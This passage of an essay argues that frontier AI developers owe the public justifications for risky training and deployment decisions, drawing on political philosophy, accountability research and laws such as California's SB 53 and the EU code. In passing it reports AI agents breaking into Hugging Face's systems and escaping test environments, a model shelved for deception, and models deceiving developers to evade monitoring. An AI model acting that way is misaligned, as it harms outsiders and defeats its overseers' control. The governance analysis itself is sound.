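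A company doesn't have to publish a reason for each decision if it can provide one on request, and it may be enough to explain the system by which it decides. Citizens need to know which rules and evidence the company used, what rationale it gave and who was responsible, but not how billions of numbers inside a model produce its behaviour. A company can provide this information even if critics are right that people never really know their own motives.

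However, Lazar asks for explanations rather than justifications, and thinks people may need explanations most when a decision was unjustified. The people at risk can also demand a justification, so a developer owes an account of both how it decided and why it thinks the risk is acceptable.

Some of these reasons may not have to be public. Lazar himself makes an exception for armies, which can't reveal their plans to the enemy but should explain them to elected representatives in a secure setting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors with deep access to non-public information check companies' safety claims. These auditors could tell the public whether a claim is true, but someone would still have to defend the standard they applied. Voters also can't remove an auditor who is too easily satisfied, as they can a representative. The third premise should therefore say that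 reasons must be public unless publishing them would defeat a legitimate purpose, in which case the public's representatives must be able to examine them.

### Whether a developer's gamble governs anyone

Lazar's conclusion applies to people who govern, and he defines governing as settling on, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions. Social media companies do this when they decide which posts to remove, and AI companies do it when they choose which requests a model will refuse. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes such companies as holding public authority in practice without the usual public authorisation.

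*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) treats a private firm as governing when its contracts and technical choices set socially important conditions that the people affected can't easily negotiate. The threat to their rights is greatest when they need the service, can't easily switch providers, can't see how the provider makes decisions and can't get an effective review.

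A training run is different because it sets no rules for anyone outside the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI wasn't governing the firm. Lazar's argument therefore applies only in part, since the litter constable needs authority to give orders, and a developer doesn't give the nurse in Leeds any orders.

But authorisation can also make permissible an act that would otherwise be wrong, and exposing strangers to grave danger may well be such an act. If a developer claims that society has accepted the risk, people need to be able to check when and how it did so. The values behind the argument also apply here. When a few executives decide whether everyone will run a risk of catastrophe, everyone else loses control over something far more important than which posts appear on a website.

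Developers also make rules of a kind. A company that sets a safety threshold is deciding how much danger to the public is acceptable, a decision people usually expect legislatures and regulators to make. The threshold binds only the company's staff, but it affects the public. Lazar's reasoning therefore supports a duty to explain thresholds more strongly than a duty to explain each training run. To understand why a particular run went ahead, people would mostly need to know the threshold and how the company applied it.

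### Whether private companies are exempt

A company might reply that only public officials owe the public reasons, and it could cite John Rawls in support. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, starts from the fact that free citizens will always hold conflicting religious and philosophical views. He argues that when citizens settle fundamental political questions, they should offer reasons they think others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens, which he calls the criterion of reciprocity. John Calvin's reasons for wanting to burn Michael Servetus at the stake for heresy fail this criterion, because Servetus could understand them but nobody could reasonably expect him to accept them.

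Rawlsian public reason covers only constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and it applies to judges, legislators, other officials and candidates for office. Ordinary citizens honour it by holding officials to it and by asking themselves which laws they would support if they were legislators. Public reason doesn't apply to the "background culture" of civil society.

Rawls also says that the principles of political justice don't directly govern the internal life of associations such as business firms, churches and universities. They don't require a church to elect its bishops, for example, and by the same reasoning Anthropic needn't defend a training run in terms that every reasonable citizen could accept.

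According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, some philosophers apply the idea more widely, holding that nobody should advocate a rule they can't justify to the people who would have to live under it. On this view, the doctrine might cover Amodei's essays, which propose legislation, even if it doesn't cover the training run.

But Rawls doesn't offer companies a general exemption. A church may choose its own bishops, but it must leave its members free to abandon the faith, because they are citizens first. He denies that the private sphere is "a space exempt from justice". Freedom of association gives a company good grounds for keeping outsiders out of its internal affairs, but much weaker grounds for secrecy about a danger to people who never joined.

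The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson rejects the assumption that only states govern. She argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. The government is private if its rulers treat their decisions as none of their subjects' business. Most American workplaces fit this description, since managers can give orders that workers had no say in and dismiss those who refuse. Anderson points out that authoritarian rulers also treat the affairs of state as their private business, and that it took centuries of struggle to make those affairs the people's business.

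Her theory applies better to a developer's employees than to the nurse in Leeds, because no AI company can sack the nurse. But her analysis of the word "private" applies to outsiders too. If something is private to me, it is none of your business. A company can therefore be private in relation to the state while some of what it does is still other people's business. Calling Anthropic a private company means that the state doesn't run it, but doesn't settle whether you are entitled to ask about a danger to your life.

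The philosopher Rainer Forst offers the most direct argument that those who endanger others owe them reasons. In *The Justification of Basic Rights*, Forst (2017) holds that every person has a basic right to justification. Nobody may subject you to an action or a norm unless they can justify it to you as an equal, with reasons that neither you nor anyone else could reasonably reject. Because this right covers actions as well as norms, it can apply to a risky decision even if that decision sets no rules for anyone.

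Forst (2014), in *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification*, argues that justice is mainly about how others treat you and only secondarily about what you have. Someone impoverished by an earthquake and someone impoverished by exploitation both need help, but only the exploited person has suffered an injustice. For Forst, domination means rule without proper reasons, possibly in a society with no institutions through which people could demand them.

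For the right to justification, Forst wants both reasons that would stand up if someone asked and actual procedures in which people can ask. A careful driver may keep quiet because elected legislatures debated the rules of the road and courts apply them. Where no such procedure exists for a developer's decisions, the developer has to state its reasons itself, even if they are good.

### Four replies a company could make

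*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some rules, including the European Commission's, require companies to state in their model reports why they went ahead with deployment. Elsewhere the law lags behind the technology, as California's reporting rule did with the Hugging Face break-in. A company might say that it owes the public nothing beyond obeying the law, but it would be odd if it owed people less of an explanation because legislators had failed to foresee the danger. The duty to give reasons may still be a moral one. Rawls insists that even officials' duty to give public reasons is moral and not legal, because a legal duty would conflict with freedom of speech.

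A more serious reply is that the government owes the public these reasons. Citizens elect governments to decide which dangers to allow. If officials let Anthropic train a model, they should explain why, and Anthropic need only tell them the truth. This fits Rawls's division between officials and private associations, and the companies' own statements that democratic governments should make the rules.

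This reply would largely succeed if governments made the decisions. Suppose a regulator had to license every large training run and published its reasons. The developer would then owe the regulator its evidence, and the public could put most of its questions to the regulator. But when a developer decides for itself whether to start a run or let its staff use a model, officials can't explain the decision, because they didn't make it and may not have heard of it. Lazar observes that technology companies sometimes govern on behalf of states and sometimes fill a void that states have left. It seems fair to expect a company that fills such a void to explain its decisions to the public.

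Even a diligent government would answer mainly to its own citizens. The farmer in Malawi can't vote in American elections, so American officials could explain themselves fully to Congress without addressing the farmer. The farmer's case is also a problem for Lazar's theory, because the farmer and Anthropic don't belong to the same political community. Forst's theory fits the case better, since the moral right to justification belongs to every person. In practice, a statement that anyone can read may be the only justification the farmer receives.

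The company could also object that in a divided society no reason will be acceptable to everyone. For example, Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but a committed pacifist may think this justifies nothing. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that Rawlsian public reason can settle detailed questions such as how much risk is acceptable, because reasonable people disagree about the underlying facts. Besch (2020), in *Forst on Reciprocity of Reasons*, makes the more basic criticism that Forst's test relies on an idea of reasonableness that leads to a vicious regress.

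These are good grounds for not requiring everyone to accept a company's reasons, but not for letting the company withhold them. Rawls notes that judges must still decide cases when the legal arguments seem evenly balanced, and that people need only be able to endorse the process. According to a review of *The Right to Justification* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Forst reserves his strictest test for matters that define people's basic standing. Lazar thinks that putting the reasons on the record, where people can object to them, probably matters more than whether everyone could accept them.

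The last reply is that reasons don't confer authority, however sincere they are. A self-appointed litter constable may explain well why you should pick up the rubbish, but he still has no authority to order you to do it. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) makes a similar point about Anthropic's "constitution", the published principles it uses to train Claude. Publishing them makes them easier to debate. But Anthropic wrote them without any democratic process, so it is in effect asking the public to trust it with political choices.

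This is correct, and it limits what the four premises can establish. A developer that states its reasons may answer the "what" and "how" questions and still have no good answer to "who", but stating them can at least reveal that gap. Lazar gives the example of online platforms that remove more material than copyright law requires to avoid liability. They are rewriting the law without permission, and people can see this only if someone explains how the platforms decide.

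*Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls on the leading AI laboratories to answer questions about control in public and in their own words, which they can do without waiting for anyone else. An honest answer might be that nobody authorised the company to take the risk, and the public would have good reason to want to know that.

### Where the duty begins

A careless driver wrongs the pedestrian she nearly hits and owes an explanation to that person, and perhaps to a court, but not to the public. The danger is brief, few people face it, the law already sets rules for her driving, and her carelessness reflects no policy that anyone could examine. The self-driving cars in Chandler were different because companies planned the tests, stood to profit from them, and endangered residents who had no comparable power over the companies.

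The owner of a chemical plant is much more like a frontier developer. The owner plans the risk, keeps the profit and endangers neighbours who can't cheaply move away. Maheshwari and Nyholm describe similar complaints against companies in Oklahoma and the Dutch province of Groningen, which drilled for gas for years without residents' agreement and exposed those residents to earthquakes. People living with such risks are surely entitled to know why a company thinks the danger is acceptable. But if a plant could at worst poison one valley, its owner owes reasons to the people of that valley and to whoever licensed the plant, and someone on another continent has little claim to them.

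The duty to give public reasons cannot always apply before a decision. The factory manager in Hansson's gas-leak example had no time to consult anyone, but could have published an emergency plan beforehand and explained the decision afterwards.

A drug maker usually owes the public less. Many patients would sensibly prefer a treatment that works better for unknown reasons to one that doctors can fully explain. Lazar accepts this and attributes it to three features of medicine: trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, and doctors share their patients' interests. Patients can also refuse treatment. The maker of a headache pill therefore owes evidence to regulators, doctors and patients, but needn't justify to the public its decision to sell it. This changes if a drug endangers people who never take it, as an antibiotic does when overuse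 breeds resistant bacteria, because those people haven't consented to the risk and have no doctor looking after them.

An AI company that sells a chatbot to a willing customer is roughly like the pill maker in the risks it poses to that customer. Once the danger spreads to outsiders, the company is more like the owner of a chemical plant, except that it could endanger the whole world and not just the people nearby. Nobody can run a randomised trial of a catastrophe, and a company racing a rival has different interests from the people it endangers.

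A duty to give public reasons seems to arise when a planned decision would put many people in serious danger that they can't refuse, and no public body has already made and explained that decision. The boundary is blurred, but a developer probably doesn't owe reasons for slightly updating an old model, and clearly does for setting a threshold for catastrophic risk. It also owes them for deploying a dangerous model internally, even though that looks like the most private decision a developer makes, because people outside the company can't refuse the risk and may not even know the company has taken it.

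## What answerability requires, and whether giving reasons changes decisions

People are answerable when they must explain and defend a decision to someone entitled to question it. A developer can't meet this requirement just by posting an essay on its website. Anyone can read Amodei's second essay, which defends the decision to keep building AI, but he chose the subject and the date, and no reader could make him answer a follow-up question.

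### What turns an account into an answer

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a single journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Answerability covers the explanation and the questions, while accountability also includes the judgement and possible consequences.

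This definition excludes several things that people often call accountability. A company that publishes its test results is transparent, but no particular person has to examine them. A company that consults the public before a launch collects opinions without having to justify what it then does. A chief executive who explains a decision to the public has no forum, because nobody in particular can reply.

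The obligation can be informal, and an organisation can impose it on itself by asking for an audit. OpenAI and Anthropic did something like this when they arranged for METR to review their incidents. Unlike the reader of an essay, a reviewer can ask follow-up questions. But a company that invites a reviewer may also be able to decide what the reviewer sees.

Scholars disagree about whether consequences are essential. Some think it is enough for the actor to report, justify and debate. Bovens argues that without the possibility of a sanction, the actor is merely handing over information. The sanction can be bad publicity rather than a fine. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, went before two courts after allegations of nepotism and corruption, and the publicity ruined her public image and career. The sanction can also come from someone other than the forum. Many ombudsmen can't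 punish anyone, and audit offices usually expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Accountability in this sense comes after the fact, so it would fail in the worst possible case, where nobody is left to hold an inquiry. Three things partly address this problem. People who expect to be questioned later often change what they do now. Some decision-makers also have to explain themselves in advance. For example, national parliaments can make ministers justify their positions before negotiations in Brussels, and a minister who fails to convince them may have to change course. Finally, AI developers make decisions in series, so a forum that reviews one training run may do so shortly before the next.

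It can also be hard to say who should answer. Many people shape a decision in a large organisation, and some of them may have left. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation liable, make the person at the top answer for everyone, blame any member for what the group did, or judge each person's own contribution. Bovens thinks the last option is much the fairest for punishment, but it requires the forum to find out who did what. At an AI company, the chief executive can accept responsibility for a release but may not know the tests well, while the person who ran the tests may not have made the final decision.

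### Who is entitled to ask

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes two views of who may hold the powerful to account. On the delegation model, people with power answer to those who gave it to them, and on the participation model, to those affected by their decisions. In a democracy the two groups largely overlap, because voters both choose a government and live under its laws. The groups differ in other settings, such as the World Bank. Governments created and fund the bank, so on the delegation model its officials should answer to people like the US Treasury secretary. On the participation model, they should answer to the poor people whose lives the bank's policies change.

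Under the delegation model, an AI developer would answer to the wrong people. Shareholders delegate power to a company's managers, but Grant and Keohane point out that there is little reason to expect shareholders to object when the company gains at the expense of outsiders. A developer that answered only to its investors would answer to people who share its interest in going ahead.

The participation model suits AI risk better, but taken literally it gives almost everyone a say in almost everything. Anyone who buys petrol would be entitled to take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. This is a strong objection to giving everyone affected a share in the decision, but a weaker one to owing them an explanation. It wouldn't be absurd for OPEC to explain its quotas to the people who buy the oil, even though they have no claim to help set them.

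In practice, 8 billion people can't cross-examine Amodei. Someone has to ask on their behalf, and Grant and Keohane see no organised global public that could choose that person. Campaign groups often volunteer. In 1995 Greenpeace demanded that Shell not dispose of its Brent Spar oil installation in the North Sea, alleging that it contained 5,000 tons of oil. After a campaign that badly damaged Shell's reputation, Greenpeace had to admit that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figure. Whoever asks on the public's behalf needs enough expertise to get the facts right, and others must be able to question them too.

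Customers can put pressure on companies too. Activists attacked Nike in the late 1990s over conditions in its contractors' factories, although the company hadn't necessarily broken any law. Such pressure works best against well-known consumer brands. It would do little about internal deployment, where there is no product to boycott.

Grant and Keohane add that accountability depends on a standard that both sides recognise. Without one, a company and its questioners could agree on every fact and still have no way to settle whether the decision was right.

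### How a stated reason binds the person who gives it

Questioning a company can be useful even if it can say whatever suits it, because a reason given for one decision tends to apply to others. If deception was a good reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, it would apply equally to any later model that behaved as badly, so OpenAI would have to shelve that model too or explain what was different about it.

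The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that someone who gives a reason for a decision places it under a broader principle, and so commits to treating similar cases the same way. The commitment isn't absolute, because a new case may raise considerations that nobody foresaw. Sherwin, another legal scholar, describes modern judges as openly making law by stating reasons from which people can deduce the outcomes of future cases.

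A judge's reasons have force partly because lawyers in later cases will quote them. A developer faces no similar challenge unless some forum provides for one. It can also give a reason that commits it to very little, such as that a model did not meet an unspecified "bar". Schauer recognised that decision-makers who can't foresee later cases may sensibly prefer to say nothing. If the law punished developers for every departure from a stated reason, they would probably learn to give vague reasons.

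Even insincere reasons can constrain people. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), the political theorist Jon Elster observed that someone who joins a public debate can't defend a policy merely by saying it is good for them. They have to say that it serves the common good, whether or not they care about it. Elster later called this the civilising force of hypocrisy, as Damele recounts in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*. Some theorists hope that people who pay lip service to the common good for long enough will come to believe in it. Elster sympathised with this hope but was wary of the explanation that people change their views only to ease the discomfort of saying things they don't believe, because people who do that haven't thought for themselves.

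The constraint doesn't depend on such a conversion, though. Elster (2015), in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*, notes that people who argue from a principle once are stuck with it later, even when it goes against them. He adds that an argument that fits the speaker's interests too perfectly won't be believable, so the speaker may have to propose something less convenient. Some constitution-makers who wanted to restrict the vote to the wealthy were embarrassed to say so, and proposed a literacy test instead. The test fit their interests less closely, because some rich people couldn't read and some poor people could. But hiding their motive made the proposal only slightly fairer, since a literacy test still kept mostly poorer people from voting.

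The need for consistency may matter more for AI developers. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements, but tied any such change to a rival's conduct. If the rival behaves well, OpenAI can't use that reason, and critics can hold the company to its statement whether or not the statement was sincere.

Reasons that present a bad outcome as beyond the speaker's control deserve particular suspicion. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, describes how negotiators use them to turn threats into warnings. In Poland in 1989, the communist government's negotiators were careful not to threaten Solidarity with a Soviet intervention, and instead warned that the Soviets were likely to intervene if reform went too far. An AI developer gives the same kind of warning when it says, "If we stop, someone worse will take the lead." This may well be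 true, but a company that is racing its rivals has some influence over whether it is true, so a good questioner would ask what the company has done to make it false.

Elster also found that making people argue in public has drawbacks. The delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 met in secret. James Madison later explained that if they had first taken positions in public, they would have felt bound to keep to them, whereas in private they could yield to a better argument. The French assembly of 1789 met in public, and its members spoke only of the public interest. But many spoke and voted against their convictions because radicals circulated lists of their opponents' names in Paris. Secrecy had drawbacks too. The Americans argued better than the French but also bargained harder, and one of their bargains was between the slave-holding and the commercial states.

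Elster therefore recommends private committees followed by public debate. Italy's constituent assembly worked this way after the Second World War. Damele describes how Amintore Fanfani, a leading Christian Democrat, partly abandoned his own motion in a closed commission, which would have been very difficult in front of the full assembly. By the same logic, a developer could let its staff argue in private about whether a model is safe, as long as someone then has to defend the conclusion in public. A wholly private process would leave too much room for bargains that harm outsiders.

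### Six questions about any mechanism

Bovens's definition and these complications suggest six questions to ask about any procedure that is supposed to make people give reasons:

1. What triggers it? If a company decides when to explain itself, it can keep quiet about the decisions that most need explaining.
2. Who must speak? The forum needs to hear from someone who had authority over the decision and someone who knows the evidence, who may be different people.
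3. Does the account come before the decision or after it? A good objection can still stop a training run that hasn't started.
4. Must the decision-maker answer objections? Otherwise it can reply to the easy ones and ignore the rest.
5. Who judges the answer? The judge needs expertise, independence from the company and some claim to act for the people at risk.
6. What follows from a bad answer? It could be anything from an embarrassing headline to an order that stops the project.

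Amodei's essay does well on the second question because the chief executive spoke for himself. It does partly well on the third because it appeared before Anthropic had to decide whether to start pretraining in January. It does badly on the others because Amodei chose to write it and could ignore any objection, his readers had no agreed standard for judging it, and he risked only criticism if his argument was bad.

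### Whether questioning improves judgement

Requiring people to explain their decisions would matter little if it didn't improve those decisions. Psychologists have tested whether it does by asking people to make a judgement, after telling some of them that they will have to justify it. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of these experiments by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that accountability sometimes improved people's judgement, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made it worse.

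Having to explain themselves helped people most when they learned about it before forming an opinion and didn't know the audience's views. It also mattered that the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, wanted an accurate answer, and cared more about how people reached their judgement than about how things turned out. Under these conditions, people tended to think harder and criticise their own reasoning. When they knew what the audience wanted to hear, they often just shifted their views towards it. When they had already committed themselves, they put their effort into defending what they had done.

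Accountability also can't give people knowledge they lack, such as a rule of statistics they never learned. In some experiments, people who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because admitting that they had ignored something felt risky.

Lerner and Tetlock's review gives no single figure for the size of the effect, and it relies heavily on laboratory experiments in which individuals made low-stakes decisions. At an AI company, lawyers and press officers can write a justification without the decision-makers thinking any harder. The company's executives also usually know what investors and politicians want to hear.

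The finding about timing probably carries over, because companies commit themselves too. Once a developer has paid for a training run and told customers when to expect the model, questioning it is likely to improve its defence of the launch without changing the launch itself. It would be more useful to ask the company, before the test results arrive, which results would make it stop.

### What happens when the record becomes public

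Central banking offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Staff of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, had long taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, but most members didn't know that anyone kept transcripts. They found out in October 1993, under pressure from Congress, and the Federal Reserve then agreed to publish the transcripts after five years.

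*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), used software that sorts speech into topics to compare what members said before and after this discovery. It covered meetings under Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee from 1987 to 2006. Hansen and his colleagues compared newer members with veterans because they expected publicity to affect newer members more, as they still had reputations to make.

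Newer members came to the discussion of the economy better prepared, covering more topics and citing more figures. But they took less part in the back-and-forth over what the committee should do. Publicity had therefore made them more disciplined and more cautious. To weigh one effect against the other, Hansen and his colleagues measured how far each member's choice of topics influenced what others later discussed. Newer members gained influence, which suggests that the added discipline outweighed the added caution.

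The study shows an influence on the committee's discussions, but not that the committee made better decisions about interest rates. There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect at an AI company. Committee members have to meet and vote under their own names, whereas a developer's executives can decide on a launch by private message. If they knew that outsiders would read the minutes, they could move the real argument out of the meeting. Publishing the record after five years may be reasonable for interest rates but would be nearly useless for a model that its developer replaces within months.

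The evidence from mining is closer to what a sceptic would want, because it concerns physical harm. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, an American law mainly about banks, required mine owners that file reports with the financial regulator to include their safety records in them. The mine safety regulator already published the same records online, so the law only made them more visible to investors. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen et al., 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to file. After the change, citations for safety violations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% relative to the other mines. Labour productivity also fell, as one would expect if the owners were putting more effort into safety.

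This is good evidence that publicity can change what companies do. Mine operators report their own injuries, so they could have lowered the figures by underreporting, but citations, which inspectors issue, fell by a similar proportion. However, the law required disclosure without requiring anyone to give reasons. The evidence therefore supports the idea that a company behaves differently when an audience with power over it is watching, but it doesn't show whether having to defend a decision has any further effect.

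The comparison with AI is weakest for catastrophic risks. Mines have enough injuries for investors to compare one owner with another, and accidents cost the owner money. Investors can't compare AI developers by their record of catastrophes. Developers could report near misses, such as agents escaping from test environments, and investors might take notice if those led to lawsuits. But a small chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the company may hardly affect its share price, since shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

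### Whether people accept a decision that comes with reasons

Companies may care more about whether the public accepts their decisions than about making better ones. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), the Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues ran experiments in which people read short fictional accounts of representatives making a decision in a school. The accounts varied in how open the process was. Openness could make people more willing to accept the procedure, but representatives who decided behind closed doors could win about as much acceptance by carefully justifying the decision afterwards. Full openness did better only when the representatives came close to the ideal behavior described in democratic theory.

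*Do We Really Want to Know?* (de Fine Licht, 2011) reports an earlier experiment on priorities in public health care, in which openness tended to lower people's trust in health care. This may be because it reminded them that somebody decides which patients will go without treatment.

These experiments measured how decisions looked to participants, who read about invented cases and could not find out whether a decision would turn out well. A persuasive justification might therefore have won them over to a bad one. The school experiment suggests that a developer might be tempted to decide in private and rely on a well-written justification. The health-care experiment suggests that a developer might also be tempted to hide the risks it accepts, because one that says frankly, "We are accepting a small chance of disaster in return for these benefits," may lose trust to a rival that keeps quiet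 about the same gamble.

Public approval is therefore a poor measure of whether questioning has worked. For mines, injury rates are a better measure, because a well-written explanation can't stop a roof from collapsing. For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent would be delaying a launch or adding a safeguard because a questioner found a flaw in its reasoning.

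## What AI developers must already publish

Since 1 January 2026, California's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required frontier developers to publish some of their reasoning, which outsiders need to read before they can find flaws in it. The law matters well beyond California because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state.

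Most of its duties concern disclosure. A duty goes further if fully complying with it requires a company to claim that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Which companies and which risks

SB 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, such as additions or multiplications. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is covered, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The law applies as soon as a company starts a training run that it intends to exceed the threshold. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including the revenue of companies under common control.

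A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

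This definition is narrower than societal risk. A model that contributed to 1,000 deaths, one at a time, would fall outside it. But the definition includes risks from developing, storing and using a model, so it covers training runs and internal deployment as well as releases.

### What companies must tell the public

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and how it reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the company's use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased weights, and its handling of risks from internal use.

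None of this requires the company to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable or to defend the thresholds it must describe. A company could apparently comply by writing that a committee approves each release once it considers the safeguards adequate, without explaining what the committee counts as adequate.

The rule for changes is stricter. A developer does not have to justify the thresholds it first sets, but if it materially modifies its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. If OpenAI loosened a requirement because a rival had released a dangerous system, it would have to say so publicly, though perhaps only after the change had taken effect.

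A company that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. This makes formerly voluntary promises legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. When SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Some of the contents are trivial, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework.

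The required disclosures are facts about what the company did. Suppose its tests showed that a model gave useful answers to three of 50 questions about making a weapon. The company could publish that result and release the model without explaining how the result bore on its decision. It could also publish the report when it releases the model, which would leave outsiders no time to object beforehand.

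### What only officials learn

SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so using a model internally doesn't trigger a transparency report. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to see them, and the public can't obtain them through the state's public records law. The developer doesn't have to argue, even to the office, that the risk is acceptable.

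Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only four kinds of incident qualify. Two are loss of control over a model and theft of a model's weights, if either causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

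The Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold partly because it injured nobody. Even when a company reports an incident, the public will learn of it only through an annual summary that combines incidents and leaves out names. The first summary is due from 1 January 2027.

Employees can sometimes fill the gap. If staff work on the risk of critical safety incidents, SB 53 forbids developers to punish them for reporting a serious danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. These provisions don't cover reports to journalists, so they would not protect the insiders who told Mills about models that were hard to contain.

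### Redactions, penalties and disputes so far

Under SB 53, a developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No official has to approve redactions beforehand, so in practice the developer decides what counts as a trade secret.

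Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest of these developers, and less for the others. The law does not let the state halt a training run or a release.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The Attorney General can therefore act against a company for giving misleading reasons for a release, but not for withholding its reasons.

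The earliest well-known allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "high", which the group argued triggered the requirement. OpenAI said it had complied, because it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised. SB 53 gave nobody a way to ask the company the separate question of whether the release was too dangerous.

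California has sued OpenAI over agents that escaped from test environments. The case is undecided, but it could subject OpenAI to closer questioning because a court can compel answers.

### New York and the European Union

Other states, including Illinois and New York, have followed California with frontier AI laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators on changes to align the act with SB 53, and she signed those changes in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies have no duties under it yet.

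New York's RAISE Act will apply to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of duties. The heavier tier falls on large developers, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act closely follows California's SB 53, so it probably won't require companies to say why a risk is acceptable either. But it gives New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to write further rules, so the department may be able to ask for more.

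The European Union's AI Act already regulates general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories must explain in their safety frameworks how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and justify that method. They must then send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the European market. In the report, they must argue that the model's remaining risks are acceptable, state what safety margins they allowed, identify conditions under which the argument would no longer hold, and describe how they decided to proceed.

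To comply with this duty, a company must give the EU's AI Office a full argument, not just a list of its tests. It doesn't have to publish that argument. It must publish a summary if this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, but it may leave out commercially sensitive material. European citizens may therefore never read the full justification.

The code also covers more incidents than SB 53. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is hurt. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that violate the AI Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

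### Anthropic's factor of 2

Some companies publish more than American law requires. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models as well as released ones, although SB 53 would have let the company confine its assessments of internal use to a confidential summary for officials. Much of the report concerns misalignment, or models that don't act as intended. Anthropic bases its overall assessment on eight numbered claims, which outsiders can dispute point by point. One claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The report also lists weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

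Another section discusses how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build their successors, progress could outpace safeguards, so Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July. The threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

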